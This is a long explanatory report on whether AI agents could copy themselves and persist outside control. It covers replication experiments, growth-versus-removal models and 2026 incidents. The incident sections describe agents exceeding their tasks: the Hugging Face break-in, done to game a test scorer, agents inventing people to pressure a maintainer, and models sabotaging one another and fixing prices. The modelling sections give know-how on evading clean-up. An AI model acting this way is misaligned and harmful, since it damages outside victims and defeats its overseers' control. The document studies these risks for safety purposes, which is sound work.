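Zhou and Freeman measured how fast small open models had been improving. They estimated that if the trend continued, models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Models that spread by carrying their own weights might follow soon after. GLM-5.2 is about 25 times larger than these models and came out in the middle of 2026, so the forecast implies that small models can match a much larger one about six months after its release.

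Press coverage in the weeks after the study repeated or disputed the forecast without testing it. The obvious test is to repeat the experiment with the best small models available at the end of December, using the same eight machines and harness. If one of them reached all eight machines in most trials, the forecast would be correct as stated. The result would not show whether the model could spread among real devices, where it would have to run at a fraction of a token per second and gain access on its own. Ideally, someone without Anthropic's commercial interest would run the test.

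Palisade's results complicate the forecast. By May, Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion-parameter limit, had already copied itself in a third of attempts, each time through a real break-in. Small models can therefore already complete a full cycle when the target has a data-centre chip and familiar software. The forecast concerns an easier break-in but a harder installation, on weak and unfamiliar devices.

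### The tests compared

No experiment has required an agent to complete every stage of self-replication as it would happen outside a laboratory. Each group of researchers made some stages easy so they could study others.

| Test | What the researchers provided | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | Access to the target | Install and start a copy of itself | 5 of 10 trials with Llama, 9 of 10 with Qwen |
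| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Access to the target | Install and start a copy of itself | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Separate tasks, some with simulated services | Complete single steps, including obtaining resources | Best model above 50% in 15 of 20 groups, with ten attempts per task |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | The address of a weak server with suitable chips | Break in, install a model and start it | Up to 33% for a model copying itself, up to 81% for one installing another model |
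| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A network of undefended machines, each with a flaw; copying tools; a pool of chips | Find machines, break in and install the harness | 20.4 of 33 machines on average; model installed in 22 of 32 separate attempts |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Eight imitation devices with open access | Find the devices, install a small model and move on | All eight in 4 of 5 trials, with GLM-5.2 in control |

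An open model can copy itself to another machine if that machine is powerful enough to run it and badly protected. Agents can also find such machines by themselves on a network where every machine is vulnerable. There is much less evidence about monitored networks where vulnerable machines are rare.

The end-to-end tests also did not require the agent to pay for a machine. An agent could rent a server instead of breaking into one, which would raise much less suspicion, but it would first have to earn or steal the money, open an account and pass any identity checks. RepliBench includes tasks like these, but tests them separately and partly with simulated companies.

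### What would settle the matter

A convincing test would use an isolated network of several hundred machines, most of them up to date, monitored as well as a competent company's network, with people responding to alarms. A few machines would have both a security flaw and a chip that could run the model. Examiners would remove the refusals from a leading open model, give it a good general-purpose harness and start it on one machine, without addresses, passwords or special copying tools. The agent would have to install its own weights on another machine, and the copy would have to do the same, until a third generation was running with no connection to the first. In a second version, the agent would start with no access to other machines and would have to rent them.

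If a model succeeded in even a modest share of runs, we would have little reason to doubt that it could replicate in the real world, though the copies might not last. Failure would be harder to interpret. If all 100 runs in a test failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, and a person who released the agent could start it thousands of times. The result would also apply only to that model and harness. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out nine months apart, and a regulator who relied on the 6% for Opus 4 would have been badly wrong about Opus 4.6.

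## Could uncontrolled copies last and multiply?

A copy that somebody deletes the next morning does little harm. To last, a population of agents must make new copies at least as fast as people remove old ones, and keep this up for months. Palisade's chain of copies through four countries ran for less than three hours on machines the researchers had prepared, so it doesn't show how long copies would survive on machines whose owners wanted them gone.

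Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks we are fast approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". In September 2026, Amodei suggested that AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year or even sooner. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the warning caused surprise among security specialists.

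### What a population needs

Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who tested copying on household devices, aren't sure what form a lasting population of copies would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes three of their suggestions: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that scams people for computing credits.

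All three need machines with enough memory, and somebody has to pay for them. Qwen3.5-122B, the model that Palisade's agents installed most often, needs at least two H100s. At $3 an hour each, they cost $144 a day. A copy that earns $160 a day has $16 left over, so it needs nine days to save one day's rent for a second copy. If hosting companies close copies' accounts sooner than that, on average, the population shrinks.

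The agents would also have competitors. Any firm can run the same open model at the same price without having to hide, so uncontrolled agents would probably make little profit from lawful work. Crime might pay better, but human criminals can use these models too. Agents that hijacked computers would pay no rent, but they would compete with other attackers for the machines. Mirai, a botnet that spread through household devices in 2016, removed rival malware from the devices it infected.

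Then the copies have to stay hidden and keep working. Owners restart machines, install updates and replace broken parts, and an agent must recover from this without help. In 2025, Black and colleagues found that leading models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to keep access to it.

Spreading across many machines helps an AI agent survive. The Toronto worm has "no single point of control" that defenders could take offline, according to its researchers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). But its copies on weak machines relied on models running on a few stronger ones, according to the research blog CleverHans. If defenders of a similar real network cleaned the stronger machines, the other copies would be unable to plan anything until they found another model.

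### METR's account of rogue replication

METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do by themselves, examined the whole route to a large population in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). The scenario runs as follows:

1. A model capable of supporting itself gets beyond its developer's control. The developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or the model copies itself out.
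2. Some copies begin to run without anyone directing them, because a person launches them that way or loses control of them.
3. The agents earn money and spend it on more computing. METR's example is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or manager and persuade a firm to send them money. With 5% of that market, agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could rent chips through shell companies or buy gaming cards, which METR estimated to be about a tenth of the computing power available for inference.
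4. The agents divide themselves among many hidden clusters of machines and use known anonymity tools, so that the authorities find only some of them.
5. The population grows to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers, enough to do serious damage.

METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to any of the five steps, but the scenario requires all of them, and the researchers disagreed about how important the threat was. By the time a model can do all five, criminals and governments with far more money than the agents may be using it to do harm directly. Uncontrolled agents would then be one of several dangerous groups, and perhaps not the strongest.

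METR still includes rogue replication among the risks it assesses. In 2025 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that neither was likely to cause a catastrophe this way. Those conclusions apply only to those two models, and they quickly became outdated, since newer models did much better in Palisade's tests.

### Growth and removal

A simple equation from population biology shows what the agents would have to achieve. Let N0 be the number of copies at the start, b the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and d the fraction that people remove per day. After t days the number of copies is:

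N(t) = N0·e^((b − d)t)

If the rate at which each copy makes new ones (b) is larger than the rate at which copies are removed (d), the population grows exponentially. If d is larger, the population dies out, however capable the individual copies are. The ratio b/d is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it is removed. Epidemiologists call this number R0, and 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic's researchers describe the defenders' task as pushing R0 below 1.

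Mirai provides a real value for d. The researchers behind *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* worked with an internet provider and followed 220 customers with infected devices. The provider put some of them in quarantine, which cut their connection to almost everything except a page explaining the problem. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were free of the infection. If owners clean devices at a steady rate, the fraction still infected after 14 days is e^(−14d), so:

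e^(−14d) = 0.08, which gives d = 2.53 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.18 per day

An infection then lasts about five and a half days on average. If copies would double every T days without removals, then b = 0.693 ÷ T. New copies just replace the removed ones when T = 0.693 ÷ 0.18, or about 3.8 days. If T is longer than that, the population dies out.

Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap devices to double in days, which is close to this limit. They estimated how long a model would take to start running on a new device at the speed they measured on their television boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports 28 to 51 hours for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours for Google's Gemma 4. The figures in the table are for the case where every attempt succeeds and each copy starts making another as soon as it finishes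 one.

| Time to set up a copy | b per day | b − d, with d = 0.18 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (Qwen, fastest) | 0.59 | +0.41 | Doubles every 1.7 days |
| 51 hours (Qwen, slowest) | 0.33 | +0.15 | Doubles every 4.8 days |
| 71 hours (Gemma, fastest) | 0.23 | +0.05 | Doubles every 13 days |
| 150 hours (Gemma, slowest) | 0.11 | −0.07 | Halves every 10 days |

A population that started with one copy and doubled every 28 hours would infect two million devices in under 25 days (about 21 doublings) if nobody removed any copies. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting that many devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work even at the fastest speed, but that figure adds up the time of agents that would be working simultaneously.

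The table still overstates Gemma's chances, because one copy occupies 15 boxes. If owners clean each box at a rate of 0.18 a day, the copy loses 2.7 boxes a day (15 × 0.18), the first after about nine hours on average. A new box takes at least 71 hours to set up, so the copy would stop working long before it could reproduce. It could survive only by keeping many spare boxes or by setting up replacements much faster. Faster setup is quite possible, because the slow figures apply mainly to unfamiliar devices. Once one agent has worked out how to install the model on a particular kind of box, it can save the steps as an ordinary script, and later installations might take minutes.

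Luck also matters while a population is small. In the standard version of this model with random births and removals, a population that starts from one copy dies out with probability d/b. For Gemma's fastest case that is 77%, but someone who deliberately releases an agent can lower it to 7% by launching ten copies at once.

No population can grow exponentially forever, because it runs out of machines. If there are K vulnerable machines and attackers can reinfect cleaned ones, growth stops at K(1 − d/b) copies. For the fastest Qwen case, this is about 70% of the vulnerable machines. In the Mirai study, however, only 5% of the customers who cleaned their devices were infected again within five months, which surprised the researchers. If cleaned devices usually stay clean, a population has to keep finding new machines and will eventually fade.

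Even so, Mirai hasn't disappeared. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, by van Eeten and Hernandez Ganan, analysed more than four years of data on its variants and described them as still among the dominant kinds of malware on household devices. People keep selling insecure devices, and others keep writing and launching new variants. An AI worm could last in the same way if different people kept restarting it.

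### Why clean-up could be slower

The 92% comes from one provider that found the infected customers and cut them off. Clean-up would probably be slower at a provider that does less. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received no notice, 58% to 74% of whom got rid of the infection anyway. If that also took 14 days, d was between 0.06 and 0.10, and a population would grow if it doubled faster than every seven to eleven days. Both Qwen and Gemma's slowest estimate would then be fast enough, leaving aside the problem of the 15 boxes.

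Other results also fall short of 92%. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,208 customers whom a provider quarantined in 2017. About two-thirds released themselves, and 71% of those had removed the infection during their first quarantine. According to *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, providers usually don't know what kind of device is infected, so they can offer only very general advice.

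Mirai was unusually easy to remove. It stayed in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. An AI copy would have to keep gigabytes of weights in permanent storage, and if it also set its software to start with the device, it would survive a restart. Mirai was also easy to find, because infected devices constantly searched the internet for more devices to infect. If a quieter agent went unnoticed for ten days before the device's owner heard about it, its average life would rise from five and a half days to more than fifteen.

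A model divided among 15 television boxes has to send data between them for every fragment of text it produces. According to Tom's Hardware, this traffic would make the model very easy to detect. It is less certain that anyone would act on the detection, since many owners of cheap television boxes never learn that their devices belong to a botnet.

An average removal rate can also be misleading when some devices are rarely cleaned. Suppose half the vulnerable devices lose copies at a rate of 0.18 a day and the other half at 0.02. A population with b = 0.10 would hold steady if every device had the average removal rate of 0.10. With the uneven rates, copies accumulate on the neglected devices and the population grows by about 4% a day, even if new copies land equally often on both kinds. Defenders therefore need to raise the lowest removal rates, because very fast cleaning by the best providers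 can't make up for providers that do nothing.

Data centres employ people to watch their machines, and the chips are expensive enough that somebody notices when one is running something it shouldn't. But an agent on a data-centre chip can work more than a hundred times as fast as one on television boxes, so it would have more chances to copy itself before anyone responded.

### Palisade's simulator

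Palisade built a public simulator to show how fast such a population could grow. It uses the times and success rates from the laboratory tests and assumes that every copy attacks more machines. With the figures for Anthropic's Opus, it projects 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

That is one doubling every 53 minutes. Clean-up at the Mirai rate would make little difference on the first day, reducing the total from 13,000 to about 11,900. To keep the number steady, defenders would have to remove half of the copies every 53 minutes. People can't investigate and clean machines that fast, so defenders would need automatic defences or machines that the agent couldn't enter.

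But the simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Another 12 hours at the same rate would produce 169 million copies, which would need far more data-centre chips than exist. Even the first 13,000 copies would occupy about 26,000 H100s if each were the size of Qwen3.5-122B. All those chips would have to be in badly protected machines that the agents could reach. The researchers call the result an upper limit and acknowledge that real agents would have to find their own targets.

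In the tests, Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which was much worse than Opus at making further copies. The simulated population could exist only if somebody published or stole the weights of a model as good as Opus. With Qwen's success rates, growth would be much slower.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* finds that better security has made major worm attacks much more difficult, and that states carried out the recent ones. It predicts that many others will attempt them if AI lowers the skill required.

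### How strong would the population be?

A population of copies can last without being powerful. Zhou and Freeman imagined one running on as many devices as Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked Android devices, had at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma 4, or 120,000 if Kimwolf had only 1.8 million devices, as Cybernews reports. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic put the combined output of the 133,000 copies at roughly that of 40 H100 GPUs, while Centrum.cz says it would be 40 at most.

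The estimate of 40 H100s is rough and probably too high. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. 华尔街见闻 gives the total as 80,000, which doesn't fit the measured speed. If 52,000 is right, the estimate assumes only 1,300 tokens a second per H100. An H100 running a small model can produce considerably more than that when it answers many requests at once, so the whole network might match fewer than 40. The boxes in the experiment also shared a local network, whereas boxes in different homes would wait longer for one another.

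METR considered a much larger scenario. If an agent needs 50 tokens a second to work at a normal speed, the Kimwolf-sized population could do the work of about 1,000 agents, which is barely the bottom of METR's range of thousands to millions of human workers. It would also be using a small model that makes mistakes in long tasks. Because each of its 133,000 copies would be very slow, the population would be much better suited to jobs that divide into many separate pieces, such as trying passwords or writing fraudulent emails, than to a long research project.

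In METR's fraud example, 100 million dollars a year would rent about 3,800 H100s continuously at three dollars an hour each, giving the agents about 95 times the computing power of the household devices. An agent that could earn and hide that much money would be more dangerous than one that had taken over every insecure television box in the world.

The devices could still do damage. Criminals already use botnets to send spam and knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. These attacks take many internet connections but little intelligence, so ordinary software would carry them out, and the AI would be useful mainly for spreading to unfamiliar devices and replacing the ones it lost.

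### Could the copies evolve?

A population of uncontrolled copies could become harder to remove without anyone improving it, if it evolved in Darwin's sense. This requires that copies differ, that their descendants inherit the differences, and that some differences lead to more descendants.

A model that copies its weights file exactly doesn't meet the first condition. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, tested whether language models could evolve by other means. He used mostly tiny models, of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, so that he could run many generations.

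In one set of experiments, Hintze ran populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations. Each model produced a program that copied its weights with small random changes and contained instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Models that played better had more descendants. On average, the survivors improved only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest rate of change, most populations died out because random changes damaged the copying program faster than selection could remove the damaged models. In 12 populations, the models stopped changing because two stray characters had turned the line that altered the weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. Models with this fault took over because none of their copies were broken.

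Evolution worked better in another experiment, where Hintze let only the useful part vary. A model wrote out a program that trained its successor from scratch, and the program deliberately varied the instructions for the game but not the rest. After 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one chip, the model played perfectly. Hintze warns that somebody could use the same method to breed a small program that exploits a security flaw. Such a program would need little computing power and have a narrow use, unlike a capable agent.

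Large models can't easily reproduce this way, because training a successor takes too much computing power. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ordinary language models, teach a new model using text that Qwen had generated. After about two days on a data-centre chip, the new model could reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on general tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one gaming card.

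A model could copy its weights exactly and then fine-tune the copy on material that it inherits and changes. Hintze thinks this might let a lineage pass on what it learns with much less compute than training from scratch, but the idea remains untested.

Agents can already pass on what they learn through written notes. When an agent in Anthropic's experiment got stuck installing a model, the harness started a new agent and gave it the old one's notes, error messages and list of failed strategies. These notes raised the small Qwen model's success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the model reached that rate by the fifth generation. Letting the model ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help because, according to 华尔街见闻, the small model couldn't work out what to ask.

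An improvement of this size could decide whether a population survives. If a fraction s of attempts succeeds and each attempt takes T days, the daily copying rate b is ln(1 + s) ÷ T. When attempts take 51 hours, a 45% success rate gives b = 0.175, just below the Mirai removal rate, so the population slowly shrinks. An 84% success rate gives b = 0.29, and the population doubles every six and a half days.

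The notes work like inheritance in the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. They don't yet amount to Darwinian evolution, because the experiment didn't let agents with better notes crowd out the others. Notes about one kind of device may also be useless on the next. But selection could easily follow on a real network, where agents with good notes would make more copies of themselves.

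Selection would favour whatever helps copies spread, which may not be what the person who released them wanted. In Hintze's experiments, errors gradually built up in the parts of a program that didn't affect its success. One lineage carried 100 facts, and 26 of them changed within 300 steps. If agents rewrite their instructions for each new copy, a worm built to steal money could likewise stop stealing it and continue to spread. A worm that copies its instructions as a file would avoid these errors.

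Uncontrolled agents might improve fastest by replacing their own model. A population that downloaded its weights from Hugging Face, as some of Palisade's agents did, could switch to a better open model whenever one came out, without paying to train it.

### Measuring persistence

Black and colleagues tested whether agents could stay on a machine, but their separate tasks can't show whether a population would grow. Researchers would have to measure b and d together. They could release 100 copies of an open model into a large isolated network with ordinary defences, let its defenders work as usual, and follow every copy until somebody removed it. If each copy left more than one working descendant on average, the population would be growing. The test should run for several weeks, to include restarts and software updates, and should report the longest-lived copies separately, because a few neglected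 machines can keep a population going.

Some of the missing numbers can be measured without an AI. Internet providers could measure how long existing malware lasts on different kinds of device, including malware that survives a restart. Cloud companies know how quickly they close fraudulent accounts. Security researchers could count the internet-connected machines with both a known flaw and enough memory for a capable model, which would give a value for K.

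Whether an agent could earn enough to support itself needs a separate experiment. Researchers could give an agent a small budget and lawful ways to earn money, charge it the market price for its computing, and supervise everything it did. If it couldn't cover its costs after three months, a population that relied on lawful work would be unlikely to grow. If it could, the time it took to save enough for a second copy would directly measure b.

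## How agents have behaved on real networks

Researchers ran the replication tests on networks they had prepared. In 2026, agents also reached real websites, companies and people, mostly through tests that went wrong. These cases are the best evidence of how agents act when they encounter obstacles or other agents without constant supervision, though they weren't about copying.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

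OpenClaw is a free, open harness that became popular in early 2026. A user installs it on an ordinary computer, connects it to a model, and gives it access to email, files or a web browser. Some users connect it to a closed model such as Claude, while others run an open model on their own hardware. Either way, the user decides what the agent may do and how closely to watch it.

Moltbook, a site where AI agents with many different owners post messages to one another, appeared in January 2026 and attracted many OpenClaw agents. Its posts are weak evidence of what agents do by themselves, because an owner can tell an agent what to post, and a model trained on human writing can easily produce a story about machines turning on people.

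One OpenClaw agent's attack on a software maintainer is more informative. According to Anthropic (2026), the agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, then published a personal attack on the maintainer who rejected it to pressure him into reversing his decision. Krueger treats this as a sign that "rogue AI" has arrived, but he doesn't identify the model or the person who ran it. Without that information, we can't tell whether the model was open or how far that person's instructions encouraged the attack.

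Krueger also mentions a Chinese agent that reportedly diverted computing power on its host system to mine cryptocurrency. An uncontrolled agent that had to pay for its own computing might do the same. But this agent used machines it already had access to, and Krueger says its reasons are unknown.

### Instructions that spread without the weights

Some writers on AI safety have suggested that a character or set of instructions could spread from agent to agent without the weights being copied. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character, standing instructions and memories in text files that the agent can edit. An agent could post its instructions on a site like Moltbook. Another agent, possibly using a different model, might read them, add them to its own files, act on them and post them again.

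Spreading a text between agents would be much easier than copying a model. The weights of Qwen3.6-27B are more than five million times larger than a ten-kilobyte text, and the receiving machine already has a working agent, so there is nothing to install. Whether the text would keep spreading depends on the same two rates as before: how often it takes hold in another agent, and how quickly owners notice and delete it. Most changes to the text would probably make it spread less well.

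The text also needs a model to act on it. As long as only a few companies offer models that are good at long tasks, those companies could search their incoming requests for the text and block the accounts involved. They could do much less if the agents could switch to open models on their owners' computers. Better open models would make this kind of spread harder to stop, even if no model ever copied its own weights.

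### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the largest documented case of agents acting together against a real organisation. OpenAI was running the agents on two closed models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test.

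The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each isolated. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task.

Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal software package store that many agents shared, asking them to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. On 27 June an alert led staff to the board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. By then agents had administrator access to the store, and on 4 July their traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI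 switched to a clean copy, blocked the flaw it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The agents built a new message board the next day. It began with one agent's request for help with an impossible task, and 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack.

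### How the agents coordinated

The agents soon divided up the work, though nobody had assigned them roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents broke these assignments into smaller ones. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

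Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and they never found a general way to cheat the test.

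On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents found ways to read files and then run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after running the first command, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also copied private data and code.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they treated helping the group as useful. At least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious.

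### What they were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong method. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might help them fool the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

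On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test score. METR's evidence doesn't suggest that they attacked Hugging Face to free themselves or copy themselves. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent can break into somebody's servers without wanting independence, and a task that requires more computing power could give it a reason to copy itself.

The research model may have learned during training that looking for other agents was a good way to finish a difficult task. OpenAI says the model trained while agents were already using the unintended message board. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

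Three investigators, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The totals for agents and messages come largely from the board's own records and are probably roughly right, but the account of motives is less certain. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the case "a major warning shot".

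### Other tests that reached real people

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a test at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also targeted real people. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

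Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. The rates per run therefore differ a good deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind with instructions for using them. In this small, real case, instructions passed between agents without any transfer of model weights.

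AISI found that a mistake in the prompt led some agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI can't say when the agents treated the people as real and when they treated them as part of the exercise.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its closed models had broken into systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had misunderstood each other and left the tests connected to the internet, while the models had been told in their prompt that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 attacked a real website that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that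 ran on 15 real systems. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into a company's application but stopped after recognising that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence that models will knowingly break rules, since the models had been told there was no real network to harm. The Hugging Face agents had been given no such assurance. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs aren't comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because Anthropic's review covered many kinds of cyber test, while AISI's runs all had open internet access.

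### Conflict, collusion and conformity

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes controlled experiments on groups of the company's own closed models. In one, researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote malware that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some of this malware copied itself, but the models did not copy themselves.

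The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic warns that more capable models don't reliably cooperate better and can also use force more quickly.

In another experiment, three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all the same. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

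Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In a test with a shared queue for computing jobs, agents flooded the system, which in one run accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Goertzel, Pitt and Altman had hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. The Hugging Face agents had comparable power and could read one another's messages, which were two of Goertzel and Pitt's conditions, yet most of them helped with the attack. A lone objector may also have little influence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time,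 but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

These results come from one company's models, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to behave less uniformly. Agents from several independent developers might therefore check one another better.

The experiments are also relevant to whether uncontrolled copies could last. Copies with the same goal might share login details and discoveries, as the Hugging Face agents did, and so spread faster. If their instructions were incompatible, they might spend much of their effort removing one another, which would help defenders.

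### Do agents copy themselves unprompted?

None of this directly measures how inclined models are to replicate, and the studies that try to measure it seem to disagree. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 models on realistic tasks and concluded that significant self-replication risks were "prevalent" under operational pressure. More than half reportedly showed a tendency to replicate. AISI has reportedly seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations.

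The disagreement may come largely from what counts as replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test in more detail. Researchers put an agent in charge of a service running on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Without mentioning replication, they put the service under heavy load or limited its resources and watched whether the agent launched more copies in response.

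In that setting, starting more copies can be good engineering, because companies routinely run extra copies of a service when demand rises and the agent has permission to use the cluster. The test can show that an agent will replicate without an explicit request, which matters if it makes far more copies than the work requires or keeps them running afterwards. It doesn't show that the agent would break into someone else's machine to replicate, or resist if the operator deleted the copies.

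AISI's result has the opposite limitation. An agent might never copy itself in a test because copying doesn't help with the task and nothing threatens to stop the agent. In that case, the lack of attempts is weak evidence of what it would do when copying was useful. The agents in the summer incidents, by contrast, had strong reasons to look for forbidden shortcuts, and many took them.

A better test would give an agent an ordinary task that would be much easier with more computing power, and would explicitly limit which machines it may use. Researchers would leave other machines within reach, on an isolated network, and record how often the agent copied itself to one of them. They would then tell it to shut down and check whether it left any copies running. Repeating the test without the limit would show how much of the behaviour was disobedience rather than a reasonable reading of the task.

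### What a known operator could do

The three gravest cases of the summer all involved closed models in the hands of their developers or official testers. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent any of them. It did mean that somebody could stop the agents, though not always quickly:

| Case | Who ran the agents | How it came to light | What stopped the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July; OpenAI later shut the models down |
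| AISI's test | AISI | AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic | AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic reviewed old records | One model stopped its own attack; Anthropic later halted tests that could reach the internet |

Hugging Face, the victim, ended the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Most of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside them ended their runs, but METR couldn't find out what. Even a company that owns all the machines can lose track of its own models for a few days. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the agents' family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

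OpenAI's control of the model still helped in responding to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. The two companies linked it to OpenAI by comparing stolen login details and other traces. OpenAI could then stop the agents, restrict access to the weights and give investigators the transcripts. If an anonymous person had run an open model on rented machines, Hugging Face could still have cut off access, but there might have been nobody to contact and no record of the agents' reasoning.

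The testers had also switched off safeguards that closed models normally have. OpenAI says its usual safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face activity, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what its models did. No one has publicly tested either claim. These tests were unusual because they ran a capable model with no outside safeguards, but anyone who runs an open model can do the same. Few people, however, could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, which would limit the scale.

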